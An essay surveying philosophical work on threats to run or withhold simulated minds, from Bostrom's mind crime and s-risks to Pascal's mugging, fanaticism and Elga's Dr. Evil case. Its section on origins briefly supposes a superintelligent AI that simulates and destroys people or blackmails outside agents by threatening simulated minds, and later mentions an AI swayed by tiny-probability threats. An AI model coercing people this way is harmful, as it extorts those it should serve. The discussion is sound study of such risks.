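# Threats to run or withhold simulations of minds, and whether they pose an existential risk

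## What a simulation threat is

A simulation threat is a declared intention to run, harm, stop or withhold simulated minds unless someone meets a demand. The idea assumes a computer that can hold minds with a welfare of their own, which nobody yet knows how to build. Philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future discuss it because such minds might one day exist in enormous numbers, and whoever controlled them could use them as hostages. Whether such threats could cause human extinction, or a loss on that scale, is a separate and harder question.

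Suppose Alice owns a large data centre and Bob holds the deciding vote on a treaty that would close it. Alice tells Bob that if he votes for the treaty, she will run a program containing a million minds much like human ones, which will spend what feels to them like a year in severe pain. If he votes against it, she will not run the program. Bob has reason to believe her, though nobody he has ever met will be harmed either way.

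Alice is the threatener, and Bob is the target, the party whose behaviour she wants to change. She demands his vote. The simulated minds are unusual hostages because they do not exist when she makes the threat and never will if she gets her way. If Bob votes as she asks, he capitulates, and the world loses the treaty. If he refuses, Alice must either back down or start the program. Starting it would make this an executed threat, and only then would anyone suffer in the simulation.

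The names come from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, which analyses how threats work and begins with a case about money. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. Paying leaves Bob with $9,000, while refusing may leave him with nothing. But pressing the button after a refusal would cost Alice $500 and earn her nothing, so Bob has some reason to doubt that she would do it. The data-centre threat has the same weakness, because running a million minds takes machines and electricity that Alice could put to better use.

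In the money case the harm falls on Bob, whereas in the data centre it falls on third parties, and Bob loses something only if he minds what happens to them. That resembles a kidnapping, except that a kidnapper has to seize people who already exist. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Bradford Saad (2023) observes that human biology at present limits both how many victims a malevolent person can create and how badly they can suffer, and that digital technology could lift both limits. He adds that a large simulation might fit into a small space, on a computer that outsiders cannot inspect, and he worries that cruelty would then be easy to hide. This secrecy could both help and weaken a threat, because Bob cannot see whether Alice has started her program, or even whether she has one.

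### What the threat assumes

Alice's threat has moral force only if three assumptions hold: minds can run on computers, those minds can feel, and Bob either cares about them or fears that he is one of them.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether someone copied it from a brain or built it from scratch. Copying would mean scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running a software model of its physiology. The usual reason to think such a model could produce a mind is substrate-independence, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised and could occur in silicon as well as neurons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, calls this view a common assumption in the philosophy of mind.

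A simulation need not contain anyone who can feel. Saad uses the term broadly, for any system that someone designs to model another process. Strategy games already simulate hundreds of interacting agents, presumably none of them conscious. Saad expects that even in a future with many conscious digital minds, most large simulations of societies would contain no conscious beings. A simulated being is morally relevant if its interests count in their own right, usually because it can feel.

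The main objection is that computation is not enough for consciousness. Its best-known defender, the philosopher John Searle, pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. By the same reasoning, a simulation of pain hurts nobody, and Alice's program is no worse than a horror film. Those who worry most about digital suffering do not claim to have refuted this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that digital minds might be able to suffer on some theories of consciousness, and concedes that this is controversial. Bostrom admits in *The Interests of Digital Minds* that there is a great deal of uncertainty and that there are no agreed criteria. Saad doubts that any existing computer technology is of the right sort, but thinks that close functional copies of brains would give us a reason to believe they are conscious. Even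 if technology keeps advancing, Saad sees only about a 60 per cent chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible.

Whether carrying out the threat wrongs anyone depends on whether the simulated minds really feel, but Bob's response depends on whether he believes they do. If Searle is right, the simulated minds can't suffer, but Bob might still give up the treaty to protect them because he takes digital feeling seriously. Bob might also be wrongly sure that machines feel nothing and ignore Alice, and a million minds could suffer as a result.

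### Bad lives and good ones, concern and fear

Alice threatened to start bad lives, but she could instead have threatened to switch off a million digital minds already living happily on her machines, or to cancel an announced plan to create a million happy minds. How much force these versions have depends on the ethics of creating people. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe several value systems that differ on this. Classical utilitarians, who subtract suffering from happiness, may count 10^20 happy lives as being as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad, so for them cancelling the happy million is a loss of the same order as running a miserable million. Others hold that it is a misfortune to live badly or to lose one's life against one's wishes, but not to never exist. A target with this view would be unmoved by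 the threat to cancel the plan but would still take the threat of deletion seriously.

Threats also differ in what motivates the target to comply. So far, Bob's only reason to comply has been concern for others. Now suppose Alice says the million minds will be copies of Bob, and that every copy who votes for the treaty will suffer. Each copy will have his memories and seem to be sitting in his office on the morning of the vote, so Bob cannot tell from his own experience whether he is the original. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several beings with the same experiences one is. Even if Bob cared only about himself, this uncertainty would give him a reason to do as Alice says.

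A target can sometimes fear for itself without that puzzle, because it may be a digital mind, know that it is one, and live on machines that the threatener controls. Saad gives the example of moving uncooperative or unproductive digital minds into certain kinds of simulation as an incentive to cooperate or produce.

| | Target moved by concern for others | Target moved by fear for itself |
|---|---|---|
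| **Threat to run bad lives** | Strangers will suffer in a simulation | Copies of the target will suffer, and the target may be one of them |
| **Threat to stop or withhold good lives** | Happy digital minds will end, or will never begin | The simulation in which the target lives, or may live, will end |

None of the four would work on a selfish target who is certain that he isn't simulated. Simulation threats could also be used for good. Citing the philosopher Adam Elga, Saad suggests that if someone ran simulations of malevolent agents and punished those who acted on their impulses, even a powerful would-be tyrant might restrain himself, because he would have reason to think he was in one of the simulations.

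### Existential risk and s-risk

Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He kept both conditions in 2013. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), combined them by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, with extinction as one way for that to happen. All these definitions require the harm to be permanent, so they exclude a disaster from which humanity recovers, however many people it kills.

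If Alice carried out her threat, the result would be horrific, near the lower edge of what Saad counts as a catastrophic risk, which is significant harm to millions of people or something comparably bad. It would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity's prospects after the program stopped would be much the same as before it ran. Her threat could still contribute to an existential catastrophe if Bob gave in and humanity needed the treaty to avoid a permanent disaster.

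An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large relative to the future suffering that one should expect and could do something about. Sotala and Gloor's 2017 definition instead requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. This is easier to apply because past suffering is fixed, while forecasts of future suffering can change. An event could meet the 2017 definition but not the 2016 one if it caused far more suffering than Earth has seen, but little compared with the suffering already expected.

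Alice's million mind-years of pain fall far short of an s-risk by Sotala and Gloor's measure. The meat industry alone was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. To create an s-risk, a threatener would need vastly more computing power than a data centre supplies. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, which is why people who think about s-risks tend to think about space settlement too.

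An outcome can fall under both headings or only one. Researchers classify s-risks as incidental (side effects of some other goal), natural (involving no agent) or agential (caused on purpose). *Factors of extortion scenarios* places threats among the agential ones. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, advanced AI systems in conflict might create something terrible as a tactic even though none of them wants it for its own sake.

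### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the idea is a short passage in chapter 8 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on ways an AI far more capable than people could fail beyond repair. Bostrom calls one of these mind crime, meaning moral harm done to minds inside a computer system. His leading example is an AI that simulates people to study human psychology and then destroys them. He adds that an AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds, or commit itself to rewarding them, to influence agents outside. It might also create simulations to make outside observers unsure whether they were simulated. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the passage, describes these two ideas as blackmail and "indexical uncertainty", another name for self-locating uncertainty.

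A commenter in that reading group doubted that mind crime belonged in the chapter. The commenter wrote that it does not stop actual humans from going about their lives and could easily happen twice, whereas the other failures on Bostrom's list leave no second chance. This is a fair objection to counting the psychology experiments as an existential risk, but it applies less to blackmail, which is meant to change what people outside the machine do.

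Althaus and Gloor argue that when one faction is compassionate and its rival is not, the rival can extort it by threatening to bring about something terrible. Sotala and Gloor use a similar idea to answer an argument by Carl Shulman. Shulman imagined civilisations devoting some of their resources to computers that produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy, and argued that even a slight bias towards kindness would leave more pleasure than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor reply that someone might deliberately build computers that produce suffering, to extort agents who care about reducing it.

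Saad gives threats an entry of their own in a list of six kinds of catastrophic simulation, by which he means simulations that contain catastrophic amounts of disvalue:

- Catastrophic research: scientists run vast numbers of suffering minds to study wars, evolution or the collapse of civilisations.
- Catastrophic entertainment: players send conscious characters to die in games, perhaps without knowing that the characters are conscious.
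- Catastrophic economies: employers run digital workers in whatever state is most productive, which might be one of permanent anxiety.
- Catastrophic manipulation: agents use simulations to make their threats credible, or to give others self-interested reasons to behave in certain ways.
- Suffering and subjugated subroutines: a superintelligent system creates minds as parts of its own workings and disregards their interests.
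- Catastrophically malevolent actors: someone wants victims for their own sake, and computers supply them.

Manipulation differs from the other five, in which the harm comes from running the simulation. If a threat succeeds at once, the simulation is not run, and the harm lies in whatever the target gave up. Saad covers manipulation in a single sentence, with one footnote to a philosopher's discussion of Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), in which civilisations run virtual hells to frighten the living into good behaviour. In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", a killer's digital copy sits in solitary confinement for thousands of years. Bostrom's passage and Sotala and Gloor's are hardly longer, and none of these writers estimates how likely such a threat is or works out how a target should respond.

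## Thought experiments in which other minds are the hostages

In "The Aliens have Landed!", a short story that appeared in 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, the threateners want everyone on Earth dead, whereas Alice wanted a vote on a treaty. The story is partly a joke, but it is the clearest case of a simulation threat where giving in would by itself cause human extinction.

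### The aliens' ultimatum

General Thud's assistant, Fred, wakes him to say that aliens have landed and humanity must surrender. The aliens are 2,376 flimsy black spheres, each two inches across. Thud squeezes one and it collapses into sand. Fred wishes Thud hadn't, because the aliens have promised to build two more in the outer Solar System for every one that humans destroy.

The aliens have no weapons, but they have hostages. A few years earlier, some people copied their brain states into a computer and put the files on the internet. Somebody sent the files over an unencrypted wireless link, and the aliens picked up the signal with radio telescopes. They have made a trillion copies of these people and are torturing the copies inside the spheres. They will keep doing this until humanity builds death camps and marches all ten billion of its citizens into them.

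Fred favors surrender because he thinks a trillion tortures are far worse than ten billion deaths. Nobody disputes the facts, since analysts have studied the spheres and the aliens' engineering diagrams. Thud yawns, fires Fred and goes back to sleep. Some time later Fred, now a short-order cook, tells a therapist about his nightmares. The therapist points out that Fred didn't care about simulated people as a teenager and could train himself to stop caring again. Fred finds nothing inconsistent in Thud's attitude, but he doesn't want to adopt it. The story ends with the therapist handing him a written procedure for changing his preferences.

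Fred's case for surrender needs more assumptions than he states:

1. The aliens are torturing a trillion simulated people and will continue unless humanity goes to the camps.
2. If humanity goes, the torture will stop.
3. The simulated people feel what people of flesh and blood would feel.
4. Each copy counts separately, even if many others are having exactly the same experience.
5. Harms add up across beings, so a trillion victims are a trillion times as bad as one.
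6. For each victim, the torture is at least as bad as death.
7. Humanity ought to do whatever leaves the smallest total of harm.
8. Therefore humanity ought to go to the camps.

In this story, the torture is a given. Bob had to guess whether Alice would start her program, but the aliens have already started theirs and sent videos.

Doubt about whether the copies feel anything helps Thud less than one might expect. There are a hundred copies for every living human, so if torture is as bad as death, a 1 per cent chance that the copies feel makes the expected harm equal to ten billion deaths, and any higher chance favours surrender. If torture is ten times as bad as death, the break-even chance falls to 0.1 per cent. Someone who agrees with Searle that simulated pain hurts nobody would then have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of it for Fred's calculation to count against surrender.

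Fred's sum, however, omits the later generations that extinction would prevent. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses an estimate from the literature on existential risk that about ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. That is ten thousand future people for each tortured copy. If never existing is a loss comparable to death, Fred's sum then favours refusal unless torturing a copy is more than ten thousand times as bad as a death. But a target who doesn't think it a misfortune never to be born cannot use this defence, and the aliens could weaken it by making more copies.

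### Do copies count separately?

The story describes the people whose files the aliens intercepted only as "some people." If a trillion identical copies count for no more than the few originals, Fred is proposing to trade ten billion lives for a handful.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks how many painful experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same physical state and that state is one of severe pain. He calls the view that there are two Duplication, and the view that there is just one, which both brains produce, Unification. He sets aside whether there are two persons, since one person might have two experiences at once.

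Bostrom defends Duplication partly by its ethical consequences. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, and people who care about pain would have no reason to object to it. He finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere. The evidence also suggests that the universe is infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever anyone does. If Unification were also true, nobody could add any pain or pleasure to the world, because every experience would already exist.

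His other argument is that, if Unification were true, we could learn much less about the world from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, a few observers will mistakenly measure 3.1. The 2.7 reading is good evidence because vastly more observers get it if it is true. But Unification allows only one experience of each exact kind, so the true reading would be no more common than the false one.

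The only explicit supporter of Unification that Bostrom could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains on an operating table with the same sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps their matching parts one at a time until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would end up on the other side of the table without there being any moment at which you crossed it, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides from the start. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about persons. At every stage there are two lumps of brain matter, and according to Duplication each has its own experience.

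His reply seems right, and Unification would give Thud limited protection in any case, because it merges only experiences that are exactly alike. Copies that start from the same file and receive the same inputs on reliable machines would keep having identical experiences, but copies that lived through different events would soon have different experiences and would count separately on either view.

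Extra hardware does not always mean extra victims. Bostrom imagines a computer running a mind and divides each of its copper wires lengthwise. An imaginary dividing line changes nothing, but a sheet of insulation stops the two halves from making up for each other's faults. Once every part is insulated this way, there are two computers and two streams of experience. Doubling the small components while leaving them joined at every step adds no experience. He also argues that unreliable insulation could produce a fractional number of experiences. So Fred could not work out how many victims there are just by counting spheres or files.

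One could also accept that there are a trillion experiences but deny that they matter a trillion times as much as one. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, separate this ethical question from the one about experience. Bostrom's example of the copied brain in agony counts against any view on which further copies hardly matter, though his arguments do not directly settle the ethical question.

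### Do the harms add up?

Scepticism about aggregation does not help Thud, although many people who dislike Fred's conclusion will want to blame it on adding up harms across individuals. Philosophers who are sceptical of aggregation deny that enough small harms to many people can outweigh a grave harm to one. They hold, for instance, that no number of headaches would justify letting someone die. Thud's case is different because each copy suffers something at least as bad as what each human would suffer in the camps.

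Some views that don't add up harms across people favour surrender even more than Fred's own. *Saving Fanaticism*, by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk, describes but does not endorse one on which the better option is the one whose worst-off people are less badly off. The number of people at the lowest level matters only if that level is the same in both options. If torture is worse than death, then on this view humanity should go to the camps to save a single copy, because refusing would leave that copy worse off than anyone would be if humanity surrendered.

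The threatener may not need many victims either. In a later piece of fiction on the same site, a foreign military obtains the digital copy of a man's son and demands the key to a defence system. The father refuses because handing it over would lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths, while his son would suffer for only a few hours. The captors then tell him that the copy will suffer for trillions of simulated hours, or millions of human lifetimes, and he starts typing the key. Because there is only one victim, he can't justify refusing by appealing to Unification or to scepticism about adding across people. He would have to deny that pain gets worse in proportion to how long it lasts.

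Thud has better grounds for rejecting the premise that humanity must minimise total harm. One commenter on the alien story said that the aliens are responsible for what they do to the copies, and that humans should look for ways to stop them without acting as though humans were the torturers. Another pointed out that Thud's job is to protect the people of Earth. Many moral theories allow such distinctions. Fred's argument works only on a target who thinks it doesn't matter who causes a harm or whom one has promised to protect.

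### Would surrender help, and would it invite the threat?

Someone who accepts all of Fred's ethics still has to ask what would make the aliens keep their word. Commenters pointed out that humanity would have nobody left to complain if the torture continued, and that the aliens might delete the copies once they were no longer useful. If the aliens do this to several species, surrender would also leave them free to threaten the next one, whereas defeating them would spare later victims.

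If there is a 10 per cent chance that the copies can feel and a 5 per cent chance that surrender would end their torture, surrender has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing any good. With a trillion copies, the expected benefit is five billion victims spared, against ten billion certain deaths. Fred's calculation therefore fails if torture is no worse than death, but the aliens could restore it by making ten trillion copies.

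A commenter gave a different reason for refusing, one that does not depend on the number of copies. On this view, humanity should surrender if the aliens would have issued the ultimatum regardless of its readiness to give in, and refuse if they would have been sufficiently less likely to threaten a species that never yields. The story does not include this information, so the commenter thought that it had no correct answer as written. Game theorists would describe this reasoning as choosing a policy rather than an act. Refusing will not help the trillion copies in Fred's case, because their torture has already begun, but a policy of refusing has the benefit of deterring threats.

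Another commenter used the example of a noisy neighbour to show which offers such a policy should cover. A neighbour who plays loud music because he loves it, and will turn it down for ten dollars, is offering a trade, while one who plays it in order to collect the ten dollars is committing extortion. The listener faces the same choice in both cases, but the extortionist would have no reason to play the music if nobody could pay him.

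The therapist's remedy, to stop caring about simulated people, looks weaker by comparison. One commenter wrote that the aliens might suspect the change of heart was not genuine, and that they would lose nothing by trying the threat anyway. The same kind of threat would also work with real people. Aliens could kidnap nine-tenths of humanity and demand that the rest kill themselves, or breed human clones to torture. A target who cares about anything can be extorted through it. But kidnapping nine billion people would be an enormous undertaking, while the aliens got their trillion simulated hostages from one intercepted transmission.

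### A threat that is almost certainly false

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) considered a threatener who, unlike Fred with his diagrams and videos, has no evidence. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. "Outside the Matrix" means that our world is a simulation and that the stranger can call on the larger world in which it runs.

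The arrows are a notation for very large numbers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.
- 3↑↑↑↑3 repeats that tower-building step in a chain of 3↑↑↑3 threes, so that each tower is as tall as the previous number is large.

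Four threes in such a tower already make a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. The number of atoms in the known universe, roughly 10^80, has 81 digits.

A target who weighs outcomes by their probability would compute

expected loss = *p* × *N* × *h*,

where *p* is how much more likely the killing becomes if he refuses, *N* is the number of victims and *h* is the harm to each. He should pay if this exceeds the cost of paying. To put five dollars on the same scale, take an example from the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, who supposes that $2,000 spent on malaria nets would save one life. Five dollars is then worth 0.0025 of a life.

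| Victims claimed (*N*) | Added chance of the killing (*p*) | Expected deaths from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 0.000001 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 |
| 10^30 | 1 in 10^20 | 10 billion |
| A tower of four threes | 1 in 10^100 | A number still about 3.6 trillion digits long |

The target should keep his money in the first two rows because his doubt grows as fast as the claim, but in the other two his doubt grows more slowly. Yudkowsky's example is a probability with a few million zeros after the decimal point, as many as the Bible has letters. Multiplying a number with trillions of digits by that probability would remove only a few million of them, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than such a number.

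Yudkowsky argues that the target cannot doubt the claim as strongly as he likes if he follows Solomonoff induction, a widely used theory of probability that formalizes Occam's razor. In this theory, a hypothesis whose shortest description takes *K* bits gets a starting probability of about 2^−*K*. Magic powers from outside the Matrix take a long description, so the claim's probability is extremely small. But the number of victims adds almost nothing to that length, because "3↑↑↑↑3" is so short. If one more arrow adds ten bits, it makes the claim about a thousand times less probable but multiplies the number of victims by a factor too large to write down.

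Several readers objected that the stranger might be just as likely to kill everyone because the target *did* pay, so the two possibilities cancel. This is a standard answer to Pascal's wager, since for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it. Yudkowsky replied that the possibilities would have to cancel exactly. People do what they say somewhat more often than the opposite, and even a one-in-a-million difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else. He worried most about an AI that calculated in this way, because it would lack the separate instinct that lets a person dismiss the stranger despite the calculation.

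The same arithmetic applies to promises. In the dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to pay back many times its value the next day. Pascal puts the chance of getting ten times his money at 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal reasonably lowers his estimate, because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims magic powers that can deliver any amount of happiness. Pascal gives this a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected return is 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If he made a mistake, it was naming a probability before he heard the size of the promise.

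### Doubting claims of power over many people

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested how doubt might grow with the size of the claim. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* dates the comment to 21 October 2007. Hanson proposed that situations in which many people get hurt should have a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. If *N* people exist, they cannot all have sole power over the fate of the rest, so a person picked at random has at most about a 1 in *N* chance of having that power. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Pascal's mugging* puts the chance of having power over 10^*n* people at about 1 in 10^*n*.

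If *q* is the probability that the target would otherwise give the story, the penalty reduces it to *q*/*N*, and the expected loss becomes

(*q*/*N*) × *N* × *h* = *q* × *h*.

Suppose the probability that a stranger will carry out a threat to kill *N* people is *q*/*N*. The expected number of deaths from refusing the stranger's demand is then *q*, whatever *N* is. If *q* is one in a million, refusing leads to an expected one-millionth of a death, whether the stranger threatens ten people or 3↑↑↑↑3.

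This is the most attractive of the replies, because it gives a reason for the doubt instead of just imposing it. It also distinguishes the stranger from the aliens, so it stops the mugging without refuting Fred's argument. Power over a trillion copies would carry a penalty of one in a trillion, about the chance of tossing forty heads in a row, and good engineering evidence could overcome that.

But the penalty can be too strong. *Pascal's Muggle*, a later post (Yudkowsky, 2013), describes a shabby stranger who offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear in the sky. A target who initially gave the offer a probability below 1 in 10^(10^100) of being real should still believe it is bogus, because the chance that he is hallucinating will always be far larger than that. So he could never learn that the offer was real, even if it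 was.

The penalty also depends on the victims being people who might have been in the target's position. One commenter replaced the victims with a vast factory farm of pigs. Others worried about a single gigantic mind whose death would be as bad as countless human deaths. It isn't clear that Hanson's reasoning covers either case.

Yudkowsky considered a simpler penalty, which would make a hypothesis less likely the more computation it requires. This would give grounds to dismiss the stranger's threat, but it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop requires less computation than a universe.

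### Putting a ceiling on value

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal says that his utility function is unbounded, meaning that there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be for him. The mugger's argument fails without this assumption. If no outcome could be worse than the loss of a trillion lives, a threat with a 1 in 10^20 chance of being carried out would have an expected loss of at most a hundred-millionth of a life, whatever number the mugger named. Wilkinson notes that many economists favour a bound of this kind.

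He thinks the drawbacks of a bound outweigh its benefits. He sees no reason why the hundredth life should matter less than the first, even though this makes sense for dollars. A bound also breaks a rule he calls Scale Independence. Suppose one gamble saves one life for certain and another has a 90 per cent chance of saving two. Whichever is better should remain better if both involve a thousand times as many lives. With a bounded function, the ranking can flip as the value approaches the bound.

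The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whom Wilkinson cites, found, more strangely, that the importance of further harm depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling, and therefore on events that no present choice can affect. Wilkinson draws on an old objection in population ethics to show that Bob might have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding how much to give up for Alice's million hostages.

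A ceiling on how bad suffering can be in total would stop Fred's argument, and justify refusing the aliens, only if it were so low that a trillion tortures counted as no worse than ten billion deaths. Anyone who accepted that ceiling would also be nearly indifferent between one trillion victims and two.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Most people treat the stranger's story as having no chance of being true. Some thinkers have turned this reaction into a rule that we should ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some small threshold. Wilkinson traces the rule to the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon and finds a modern defence in the philosopher Bradley Monton. Monton argues that the usual case for weighing outcomes by probability relies on luck evening out over many repetitions, but a person lives only once, and too briefly for extremely rare gains to come in. Wilkinson grants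 that this argument has some force when a person's own life is at stake, but finds it weaker in ethics, since countless people make decisions that affect how the world goes.

He uses an argument from Beckstead to show a drawback of the rule. A 0.999999 chance of saving 10^10 lives looks far better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying the chance by 0.999999 again and raising the number of lives to 10^(10^10) looks better still. After about 35 million such steps, the chance is below one in a quadrillion. If every step is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from each step to the next, the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

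Someone who ignores tiny probabilities must at some point refuse to reduce the chance of success by even one part in a million, however many more people could be saved. Wilkinson concedes that one might find this easier to accept than the conclusion, but adds that our instincts about small probabilities are poor. In one study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

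Kowalczyk's argument is harder to dismiss. A volcano threatens two islands, and a captain has time to reach only one of them. One person lives on the small island, which he can certainly reach. Four live on the large one, which he can reach only if the sea is calm, with a chance of one in three. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on which island. Each then has a 3 in 15 chance of rescue if the captain heads for the small island and a 4 in 15 chance if he heads for the large one, so trying for the large island is better for all five. Learning who is where should not change which course is better, because only the number of survivors matters, not who they are.

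The reasoning works for any numbers. With *n* people on the small island, *m* on the large one and a chance *p* of getting through to the large one, each person's chance of rescue is *n*/(*n* + *m*) if the captain heads for the small island and *pm*/(*n* + *m*) if he heads for the large one. The large island is better whenever *pm* is greater than *n*, however small *p* is. Each islander is only choosing the higher of two chances of survival, not giving up a certain good for an unlikely one. Kowalczyk concludes that the captain cannot reasonably ignore a possibility that no islander should ignore, and compares the case with ones that the philosopher Petra Kosonen discussed in 2021.

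But the danger from the volcano doesn't depend on what the captain is expected to do, whereas a stranger may have invented the danger because he expected to be paid. So although the islands example shows that a tiny chance of saving a vast number of lives can be worth taking, it doesn't show that one should pay the stranger.

### Accepting fanaticism

The remaining option is to accept the arithmetic. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability above zero and any modest good, there is some finite good large enough that having that probability of it is better than having the modest good for certain. He defends this view, and his leading example also involves simulated minds. A donor can save one person from malaria for certain, or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to run on computers in the distant future. Wilkinson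 admits that his intuition is against funding the research, but he accepts the fanatical answer because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that fully satisfying the intuitions against fanaticism requires giving up at least one of three plausible principles: that "better than" never runs in a circle, that a minimal principle of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. He is more cautious than Wilkinson about the positive case for fanaticism, and thinks that defending even a weak form of it requires more contentious premises.

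A fanatic does not have to pay everyone who names a large number. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If the expert's estimate could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, and a fanatic could reasonably be unsure whether donating is better than saving one life for certain. With 3↑↑↑↑3 victims, though, the margin of error would justify such doubt only if it included a probability of zero.

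The five-dollar demand makes accepting fanaticism look less harmful than it is. The same calculation would support far larger demands. Ten billion deaths are as negligible as five dollars against 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, so a target who pays the stranger for this reason should also march into the camps if the stranger asks. Fred's case at least included a sphere to examine. Yudkowsky saw the danger that an AI might weigh "the mere Earth" against a tiny probability of a larger loss.

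Balfour shows that a fanatic would be vulnerable even to a mugger who claims no magical powers. His mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and warns him that a secret organisation is preparing a plague. He says the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and will lose its electricity unless it sells one more pint, so Pascal should buy him one. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint is worth ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out early anyway, which reduces the value to a tenth of a life, but he still buys the pint. (The mugger converts the tenth of a life to 200 days, but on his own figure of 20,000 days in a life it should be 2,000.)

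The mugger then explains that Pascal will face the same problem for the rest of his life. Driving to one shop rather than another might cause a collision with a diplomat on the way to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally absurd story in which the other shop is the dangerous one. But he has no reason to think the two risks are exactly equal, and the slightest difference outweighs everything else he cares about, so he would have to commit murder if the calculation favoured it.

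A policy of never giving in to threats would not have helped Pascal in the pub, because the mugger says he is only passing on a warning and that the plague, if it exists, will come from someone else. Refusing to pay extortionists can make extortion less common, but it does not affect a danger that was never aimed at the target.

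## Thought experiments in which the target may be one of the copies

Thud could ignore the aliens' hostages because he didn't care about them and knew he wasn't one of them. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga describes a target who is just as indifferent to others but loses that certainty, and argues that this target should give in.

### Dr. Evil's message

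Dr. Evil plans to destroy the Earth with a bomb launched from his impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both men are now reading the same words. If, within ten minutes, Dup does what would amount to surrendering, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

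The Force can't reach Dr. Evil himself, and he doesn't care about Dup. Before the message came, he might have reasoned that any duplicate would wrongly believe he was Dr. Evil, but that this was no concern of his. After reading it, he might instead reason that Dr. Evil and Dup are both in his current state of mind, so he can't be sure which of them he is. If he is Dup and refuses to surrender, he faces torture, and his plans aren't worth that risk. Elga argues that this second line of reasoning is correct and that Dr. Evil should surrender.

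### Why the odds should be even

Elga starts with a simpler case, in which O'Leary is spending the night in the boot of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes at one, he ought to be unsure of the time, because he would remember no earlier waking at two either. Dr. Evil's memories are inconclusive in the same way. He and Dup both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, so whoever reads the message can trust that somebody had that childhood but can't be sure it was him.

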